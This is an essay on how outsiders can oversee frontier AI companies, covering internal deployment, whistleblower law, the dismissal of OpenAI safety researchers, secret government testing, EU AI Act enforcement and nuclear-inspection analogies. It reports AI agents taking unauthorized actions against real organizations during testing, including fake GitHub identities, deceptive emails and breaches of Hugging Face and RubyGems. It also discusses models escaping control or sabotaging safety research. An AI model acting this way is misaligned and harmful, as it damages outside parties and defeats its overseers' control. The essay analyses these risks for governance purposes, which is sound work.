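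The most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them, according to Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). A developer might keep such a system to itself for a while because it can speed up the company's research, competitors can't study it, and the company doesn't have to pay to serve it to millions of customers. During that time, the system escapes any check that begins with a release. The developer doesn't publish a safety report, outside testers don't receive a copy, and ordinary users can't notice problems.

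Apollo's report focuses on two outcomes. In one, a misaligned model helps build its successors until the company loses control of them. In the other, the company uses its internal systems to accumulate power without anyone outside detecting it. The second outcome requires no malfunction, because the model could be doing exactly what its owners want.

Withholding a model can be a sensible safety measure and still leave outsiders with less to examine. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it found the model unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. This protected customers, but an outside check tied to the release would never have happened, even if OpenAI's own staff went on using the model.

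Google DeepMind's 2025 framework extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. These reviews are less useful against executives than against a misbehaving model, because the company conducts them and its executives see the results. Apollo's report proposes that companies also write down who may use an internal model and for what purposes, and tell selected outsiders about its abilities. A written rule would at least make a secret project a breach of policy, which would give employees something definite to report.

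### Anthropic's changed promise

In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities. It dropped that promise in its revised Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now commits to delay only under narrower conditions, including having a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's main reason for replacing its old promise was that stopping alone might make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that a unilateral pause would not have helped anyone. Anthropic also said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that a company could not reach the highest levels of security without help from the state. It committed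 instead to regular reports on the risks of its models, outside review of some of those reports, and a public roadmap of safety work.

These are serious reasons, and a policy that Anthropic follows may well be better than a stricter one it would have broken. Anthropic made the change openly, so critics could object. But the revision shows how little a company's own rule can restrain the people who run it. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company. No outsider had to agree, and nobody who had relied on the original promise could enforce it. Leaders with worse intentions could make a similar change and give similar reasons.

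OpenAI's current pause on its most capable models has the same weakness, because OpenAI imposed it on itself and can end it. Twenty House Democrats therefore had to ask Altman to keep the pause until independent oversight exists, which they did in a letter on 29 October (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

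Executives can control documents, models and policies much more easily than what several thousand employees remember. Employees also know which records to ask for. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. OpenAI's reply of 31 August to an earlier congressional letter did not mention these warnings, and without the employees Congress would probably not have known to ask about them.

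Companies can use money to keep employees quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. His refusal put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that bore his signature and contained similar powers over departing employees' shares. Whether or not he had read them closely, the agreements had discouraged people from speaking without anyone having to threaten them.

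In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to support a culture of open criticism, and to let employees report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organization. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who go public after other channels fail, though they said employees should still avoid releasing trade secrets unnecessarily.

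Sayidali and colleagues explain why ordinary whistleblower law didn't help the signatories. It mostly protects people who report violations of the law, and the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal. An employee who thought a new model was dangerously hard to monitor could have been right and still had no protection.

### What whistleblower laws protect

California has passed a law meant to fill some of this gap, European whistleblower protections now extend to the EU's AI Act, and the US Congress is considering a federal bill. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office, cites companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as the reason for the bill. The table summarizes all three measures.

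| Law | Who is protected | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of the law | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate |
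| EU Whistleblower Directive, extended to the AI Act in August 2026 | Employees, contractors, applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not yet passed | Current and former employees and contractors | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond properly to a specific danger | Congress, the Justice Department, or their employer |

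One feature of California's law, its protection for employees who report concerns, is suited to cases where a company's leaders are the problem. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company and must pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

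But the law's definition of catastrophic risk fits a leadership plot poorly. It covers AI that helps make weapons of mass destruction, carries out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. A model secretly loyal to the chief executive would be under the control of its developer, or at least of the person running it. An employee who discovered the loyalty might have to show that the plot involved one of the listed harms, or that the company had lied in its published safety documents.

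European law protects more kinds of whistleblowers than American law does, but only when they report a breach of the AI Act. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, which may exclude much of what a company does with an internal model. Most researchers at the leading developers work in the United States, where they would usually rely on American law.

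The federal bill would do the most for a researcher concerned about conduct that isn't clearly illegal. It would treat an AI company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety as a violation, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and twice the lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026). Senators from both parties support the bill. Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it remains pending. If this Congress ends in January without passing it, a member will have to reintroduce it.

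*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and that their oversight plans include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. That could also help employees, since a committee that already has the right questions can put them to executives directly and may not need to identify who suggested them.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

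On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had co-written Apollo's report on internal deployment before joining the company. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reposted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

During the summer, researchers at several companies worried about new model designs that might reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Ryan Greenblatt, who also took part in the August investigation, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni and others wrote a similar proposal inside OpenAI. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused", and the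 company began looking for the source of the leak.

OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Greenblatt. About a week later, the company dismissed all three in separate meetings held at the same time.

OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October (quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*), its research leaders said the investigation had found a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. They said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI doesn't dismiss people for doing so. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal wasn't an approved channel but that using it was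 not the only reason for the firings. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company later referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details.

The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him verbally that the problem was how he communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says he had permission to speak with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it. Greenblatt denies that he leaked anything to The Information.

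Wang's case is somewhat different. She says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the complaint against her was.

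Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI had a legitimate secret to protect, since a rival that learned how its newest model is built could save a lot of work. Anthropic has told its staff to share information freely with METR under their new agreement, but it makes an exception for model architectures. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* adds that only weeks earlier the authorities had arrested a man accused of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. Disappearing messages also remove the records that would show whether someone had leaked. OpenAI had tolerated much public criticism. On 11 September, Korbak himself posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad he was allowed to say so.

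But OpenAI dismissed three outspoken people at once, at least two of them after contact with outside researchers, and has not said what information they mishandled. Korbak points out that disappearing messages are common security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI had earlier dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024, over an alleged leak, and he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. A company can also have a genuine reason to dismiss someone and act on it more readily because that person is inconvenient. Balesni says part of him hopes the three dismissals simply resulted from a badly run investigation after an exhausting summer.

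The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on the motive. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. In August, he had argued inside OpenAI that METR wouldn't get enough access. Outside investigators need employees who will raise such problems inside the company, and the next person in that position may decide to say less. Apollo's November contract will probably add to this reluctance. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, they must bring in the company, so a nervous employee is unlikely to try. In their 29 October letter, House Democrats asked what the three had shared and with whom, whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns, and whether Altman would promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November for answers.

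Whistleblower law might not have protected the three even if their account is right. California protects reports to officials and to people inside the company who can act on them, and the federal bill would also protect reports to Congress. Neither covers reports to an outside evaluator such as METR or a researcher such as Greenblatt, although employees in this field often speak to them first. Legislators could extend protection to reports made to accredited evaluators. They would then need to specify how much technical detail an employee could share, because a company can't reasonably be expected to let staff give its model designs to any self-described auditor.

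### When few people know, or AI does the work

Retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe OpenAI's dismissal of a safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Colleagues who can't tell why she was fired may assume it was retaliation and keep quiet. Stronger laws would help, and some proposals for finding hidden computing also include payments to employees who reveal it.

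No law can help if nobody who knows is willing to talk. Suppose *n* people know about a dangerous project and each has a chance *q* of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The table shows what happens if better protection raises each person's chance of reporting from 5% to 15%.

| People who know | Chance of a report at 5% each | Chance of a report at 15% each |
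|---|---|---|
| 100 | Over 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 20 | 64% | 96% |
| 3 | 14% | 39% |
| None outside the plot | 0% | 0% |

The figures are invented and probably too optimistic for small groups. A leader who needs only three helpers can choose the three most loyal people in the company, and each will know that if anyone reported the project, suspicion would fall on very few people. A project with 100 uneasy engineers, on the other hand, would be hard to keep secret under almost any law. Whistleblower protection is therefore most useful for projects of moderate size, where enough people are involved that one of them might speak, but fear keeps most of them silent.

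AI makes it more plausible that a small group within a company could run a project without other employees knowing. If AI writes the code, runs the experiments and drafts the safety report, a project that once needed 100 engineers might need three. The other 97 may still work for the company, but they would have nothing to report because they wouldn't see the work. NPR reported in November that Anthropic's use of AI to speed up model development had led some researchers to ask how close companies are to building more powerful models autonomously.

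Employees would lose influence as well as information. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that pressure on AI companies has worked partly because they fear losing staff and failing to recruit. Altman's return in 2023 shows how strong this pressure can be, though staff used it then to support the chief executive against the board. A company that could replace most of its researchers with AI would have much less reason to listen to them, whichever side they took.

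AI systems could in principle help guard against a company's own leaders by refusing improper orders or reporting them to the board. Companies would have to be careful, because a model that misread an ordinary security test could accuse innocent people or send secrets to the wrong place. The safeguard would also be weak against leaders who control the training, since they could remove the tendency to report from the models they use and leave it in the ones auditors examine.

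## Laws that compel companies to give access and information

Employees can tell an overseer which records to ask for, but usually only a government can force a company to hand them over. The European Union gained that power over AI models in August 2026, and a few American states have passed weaker laws. Most government testing so far has happened because developers agreed to it.

### Testing by agreement

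In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that in May CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the developers it already worked with, Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI focuses on national security risks such as hacking and biological weapons. Hatheway doubts its independence, partly because it describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

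These agreements can give testers much more access than a customer gets. According to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*, CAISI examines unreleased models with their safeguards reduced or removed.

Britain's AI Security Institute also needs developers' consent. In July it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with important cybersecurity filters switched off. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. These included creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute disclosed this itself, although it also reflected badly on its own network controls. Voluntary testing can therefore produce candid public findings, but a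 developer that disliked such a report could withhold its next model, and neither institute could legally require access to it.

### The unpublished White House framework

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary process for reviewing the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials finished the framework by the start of August and presented it to a few companies at the White House on 4 August. Semafor reported that officials told the companies the government would not publish it.

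Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people who attended or heard about that meeting. By Nolan's account, it covers closed-source models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that are state of the art and present a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. They keep the model in a high-security environment, log access to it in detail and limit use by the company's employees.

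The limit on employees may come too late to matter much, because officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible. By the time a review begins, the company's staff may have been using the model for months. A research model that the company never meant to release, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, would presumably not go through the review.

Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the test results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but outsiders have no other account of how it went.

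Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the White House AI framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal bodies on 1 September to get it. It argues that the executive branch may be choosing which companies can release their products without Congress or the public knowing the rules (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). More than two dozen organizations, including groups as far apart politically as Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen, also asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

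On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) says they include a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The government cited three exemptions for the framework, including one for classified information. This is a little surprising because TecnoAndroid had reported that only the benchmark for deciding which models count was classified, not the framework itself.

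### What a private channel hides

There is a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. Some tests also reveal weaknesses in a government's own systems. In July the European Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic over how to test its Mythos model without endangering essential infrastructure or letting the company learn sensitive information, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. Developers may also tell officials more if competitors can't read what they disclose.

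These reasons apply much less to the rules. Financial auditors follow published standards without disclosing which invoices they will check. A White House spokesperson, quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, argued only that unclassified documents were not necessarily something to "broadcast" to everyone. That is true, but the spokesperson didn't explain what harm publication would do.

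Secrecy about who took part makes the work harder for everyone else who oversees AI companies, because a private channel removes one of the independent sources that could expose a lie. If a developer releases a model and says the government has seen it, a state regulator, an insurer or a hospital buying the product can't tell whether the model passed, failed and went on sale anyway, or never entered the review. And if the developer gave Washington a different account of the model from the one it gave Brussels, neither government would find out unless they compared the two accounts.

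It also hides what the government does. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the White House was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. If officials can speed up or delay a release, they can reward companies they like, and a company can offer favours in return. Protect Democracy has not shown that this has happened, but the present arrangement would make it hard for anyone to prove.

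A government could avoid most of this by publishing the criteria, the names of the companies and whether each review finished before release. It could keep the questions and detailed results secret and show them to a few members of Congress. Companies that were not at the meeting would then also know what they were volunteering for.

### What the EU can demand

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now take four steps against a developer.

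1. **Request information (Article 91).** The Commission can ask for the documents that the act requires a developer to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. It has to give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
2. **Evaluate the model (Article 92).** If the answers are insufficient, or if it suspects a large-scale risk, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code.
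3. **Order changes (Article 93).** The Commission can require the developer to comply with the act or to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
4. **Impose a fine (Article 101).** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to developers that intentionally or negligently ignore a request, supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, refuse access for an evaluation or disobey an order.

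These powers are much stronger than any the August investigators or the embedded evaluators have. OpenAI could refuse METR access to a model without legal penalty, but refusing the Commission could lead to a large fine. The Commission can also choose experts whom the developer has never worked with and doesn't pay.

The main weakness of these laws is that the developer still supplies the documents and the model. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes a power to inspect premises and interview people, but this power applies to certain AI systems, such as products that a company builds on its own model. For the model itself, officials seem to rely on what the company sends them. If it sends the wrong snapshot, an evaluation under Article 92 will examine the wrong snapshot, as any other audit would.

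The act is also vague about how safe a model has to be. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that neither the act nor the guidance on it specifies how much a developer must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction. A company could therefore report weak safeguards truthfully and still argue that it had done enough.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice fills in some of the act's detail. Companies sign it voluntarily, and following it is one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

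Signatories promise to test their riskiest models and to have independent external evaluators test them too. They can skip the external tests if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. Once a model is on the market, they also have to give some outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, to any reasoning it writes, and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

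An outside evaluator could do a lot with that access, and the code offers it without requiring a special relationship with the company. But the developer picks the evaluators and decides, at least at first, whether a new model is similar enough to an old one to skip outside testing. Free access begins only when the model goes on sale, so it doesn't help with a model the company keeps for its own use.

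### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests within a month of getting its powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date is probably right, since Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August.

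The Commission sent one set of questions about security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor the use of their models. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 reported that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, including some from Chinese companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about their agents' break-ins at other organizations. Both had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). A legal power should add a way to respond when a company provides too little. A company can give little information to an investigator who relies on voluntary cooperation and wait for the investigator to leave, but the AI Office can demand more by a deadline and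 threaten a fine.

The Commission hasn't gone further yet, at least in public. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted in mid-October that it had found no breach of the act and punished nobody. A spokesman had said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These could be more useful than the threat of a recall, because officials who run a model on their own computers don't have to trust the company's account of how it behaves.

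### Incidents during testing

The act may not cover the break-ins, because it exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. The lawyers Euronews consulted think the act doesn't apply, but a Commission official said it can if a model escapes its test environment and the escape affects the EU market. Hardwareluxx adds that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents in effect carried out such a test on Hugging Face, though OpenAI hadn't planned one.

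The official's reading seems to fit the law's purpose better, since a research exemption makes sense mainly while the research stays in the laboratory. But under that reading, the act covers a model only after something has gone wrong outside the company. If an internal model quietly sabotaged its developer's own safety research, the exemption would probably still apply, because nothing would have escaped.

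The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. Developers must tell the AI Office about "serious incidents" without undue delay, but the act doesn't precisely define how serious an incident must be to qualify. OpenAI did notify the Commission about the Hugging Face breach. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official saying that OpenAI and Anthropic both described their incidents to the Commission before the public heard of them.

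OpenAI did not file a formal report on an episode in May in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Outside security researchers revealed the episode in September. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the company had also not reported its agents' use of a German-language website as a message board. OpenAI says the agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents tried to exploit a security flaw there.

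Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious" narrowly. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, thinks that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that later incidents may not be. Even an honest company could easily be unsure whether to report a case like RubyGems, and a dishonest one could use that uncertainty to report only what others were about to discover. People outside OpenAI had their own evidence of both the Hugging Face and RubyGems incidents, so the company could not have kept either quiet indefinitely.

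### American laws and bills

American state laws mostly require developers to publish information, and give officials little power to check it. The table compares two of these laws and a California bill with the EU's rules.

| Measure | Who examines the developer | What the developer must show | Penalty for refusing or lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office, or experts it appoints | Documents, answers and access to the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |
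| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Nobody inspects; a state emergency office receives reports | A safety framework, reports on new models, and critical safety incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports | Similar disclosures, with incidents reported within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
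| California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Private bodies licensed by the state, if the developer volunteers | Whatever the private body requires for a certificate | Loss of the certificate and of the protection it gives in lawsuits |

SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risks, so a lie in a safety report is itself an offence. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* notes that developers must also assess whether a model could evade oversight while they use it internally. They regularly send summaries of these assessments to the emergency office. But the developers write the summaries themselves, and the law exempts them from public records requests, so they form another private channel to the state. Just Security observes that neither California's law nor New York's lets a regulator stop a company from deploying a model.

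SB 813 would reward developers that get certified instead of penalising those that don't. A certified developer would have a defence if someone sued over injury or damage that its model caused. This might appeal to a careful company, but one with something to hide could decide not to apply, or look for the most lenient certifier. As introduced, AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would make AI auditors enrol with the state and let people report their misconduct. That could help expose an auditor who colludes with a developer, but the bill wouldn't require any developer to be audited.

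Illinois went further in 2026 by passing SB 315, the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). A company covered by such a law can't decline an audit. But the Gujarat trial suggests that compulsory audits will achieve little against a dishonest company if it chooses and pays the auditor, since Gujarat's audits were already compulsory before the reform.

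The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would put oversight of the most advanced AI in a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, told Nolan that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The bill is partly a response to the White House framework, in which the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count. When a company is hostile, though, the overseer's power to demand original records and run the model itself matters more than which agency is in charge.

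States can still make a good deal of difference through how they apply their existing laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, and the breach was the most serious known incident of its kind. It still reportedly fell outside SB 53's reporting duty, because the law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. There are four kinds:

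- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and presumably did far less damage, so it doesn't fit the first three kinds.

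The fourth comes closest, but Goyal and colleagues read it as covering only what a model does outside an evaluation, which would exclude the breach. The breach could arguably still count, because ExploitGym tested whether agents could exploit software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. But the deception would also have to be evidence that a catastrophe had become materially more likely, and the developer is the first to judge that. If the developer decides it isn't, it doesn't have to tell anyone that it considered the question.

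Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required safety evaluations and let the attorney general sue over catastrophic harm. Wiener then wrote a narrower law, SB 53, which he now calls a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has also asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one in July, and it could help a careless developer, as OpenAI's own slowness to notice the breach shows. Monitoring does nothing against an adversarial developer unless the alerts also reach somebody outside the company.

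### The price of refusing and the price of lying

A fine deters a company only if it expects the fine to cost more than the violation is worth. Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, so that the maximum fine under the AI Act is 3% of that, or €600 million. If it gives the Commission false information and has a 10% chance of getting caught, its expected penalty is

0.10 × €600 million = €60 million.

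Suppose also that a truthful answer would force the company to delay a launch, at a cost of €150 million. The table shows what each choice would cost a company that cares only about money, if the Commission always imposes the maximum fine.

| The company's choice | No law | Law, with a 10% chance of catching a lie | Law, with a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer truthfully | €150 million | €150 million | €150 million |
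| Refuse openly | Nothing | €600 million | €600 million |
| Answer falsely | Nothing | €60 million | €240 million |

Without a law, the company has no reason to risk lying, because it can simply refuse to answer. If a law is in place and a lie has a 10% chance of detection, refusing costs the company the most, because the Commission always notices a missing answer, and lying costs it the least. At that detection rate, the law turns an uncooperative developer into an adversarial one. Telling the truth costs the least only when the chance of detection exceeds 25%, which is €150 million divided by €600 million.

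The figures are invented, and they leave out a lot. Regulators seldom impose the maximum fine, and a company can spend years appealing. But a company caught lying may also lose customers, employees and access to the European market. Volkswagen's lies cost it far more than the fines it paid. Fines would have the least effect on leaders who were using AI to seize power, since they would expect either to be gone before the fines were due or to control the officials collecting them.

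The example exposes a serious weakness in SB 53. The fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than a company of this size turns over in half an hour. Even if detection were certain, that fine would not deter the company from a lie worth €150 million.

Compelling companies to answer also changes what an overseer can learn from their answers. When companies could refuse freely, a refusal was at least a warning sign. Once the law penalizes refusal, the companies with the most to hide submit files that look as complete as everyone else's, so a complete file is weaker evidence of safety. But a false answer to a regulator is a specific written statement, which an employee can recognize as a lie and a victim's logs can contradict years later. A prosecutor can show that the company lied without proving that the model was dangerous.

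A higher maximum fine would make lying less attractive, but in this example, with a 10% chance of detection, it would have to reach 7.5% of turnover before lying cost as much as telling the truth. Improving detection may be easier. Regulators can compare a company's answers with evidence from victims, test models on their own machines and ask for original logs instead of summaries. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to tell officials that a convincing answer is false.

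Regulators could also punish refusal less than lying. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can already send a simple request that nobody has to answer for the AI systems under its exclusive jurisdiction, but a company that answers can be fined for misleading the office. A company with something to hide then has a reason to stay silent, and officials will notice the silence. The first requests to model developers were also titled "Simple request for information", although Article 101 appears to allow fines for ignoring them. If a company stays silent, the AI Office can follow up with a formal decision. After that, lying again saves the company money unless officials have another way to check its answers.

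## Nuclear inspections and proposals to verify AI companies without trusting them

Nuclear inspectors have spent decades looking for ways to check declarations that may be false. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, which sends inspectors to check. Inspectors mostly confirmed that declared material was still where it should be until 1991, when the case of Iraq showed how much a state could hide from them.

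### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). Iraq had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store there, which occupied little more than a quarter of the site. On 27 November 1990, almost four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the IAEA announced that it could account for all the material under safeguards (Hansard, 1990).

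That conclusion seems to have been correct. But after Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare everything, and by July 1991 it had admitted to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. It had also worked on three ways of enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the form that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. In September inspectors found a progress report on the design of a weapon. That November a British minister said that the inspectors' reports had indicated no significant diversion of declared material, yet Iraq had got around the safeguards (Hansard, 1991).

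Iraq behaved like an adversarial AI developer that appears to comply while choosing what overseers see. During the bombing, it had moved its declared reactor fuel to pits in farmland. It readily showed inspectors the pits and helped them measure the fuel, but elsewhere at Tuwaitha they found buildings stripped of equipment. Somebody had apparently wrecked some of these buildings further after the air raids and scattered debris to hide the traces.

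Evidence that Iraq had not chosen to supply revealed its enrichment programme. At Tarmiya, a site that supposedly made transformers, inspectors noticed an enormous electricity supply and rows of identical electrical cabinets. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs as soon as the first inspection team had left the country. The discs turned out to be magnets for an enrichment method that the United States had abandoned in the 1940s.

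The second team went to the military camp that held the magnets, but Iraq kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the magnets were gone. Three days later inspectors located them at another camp and arrived there without warning. While guards argued with the team at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Their colleagues caught up with the convoy of nearly a hundred heavy vehicles and photographed the magnets on them.

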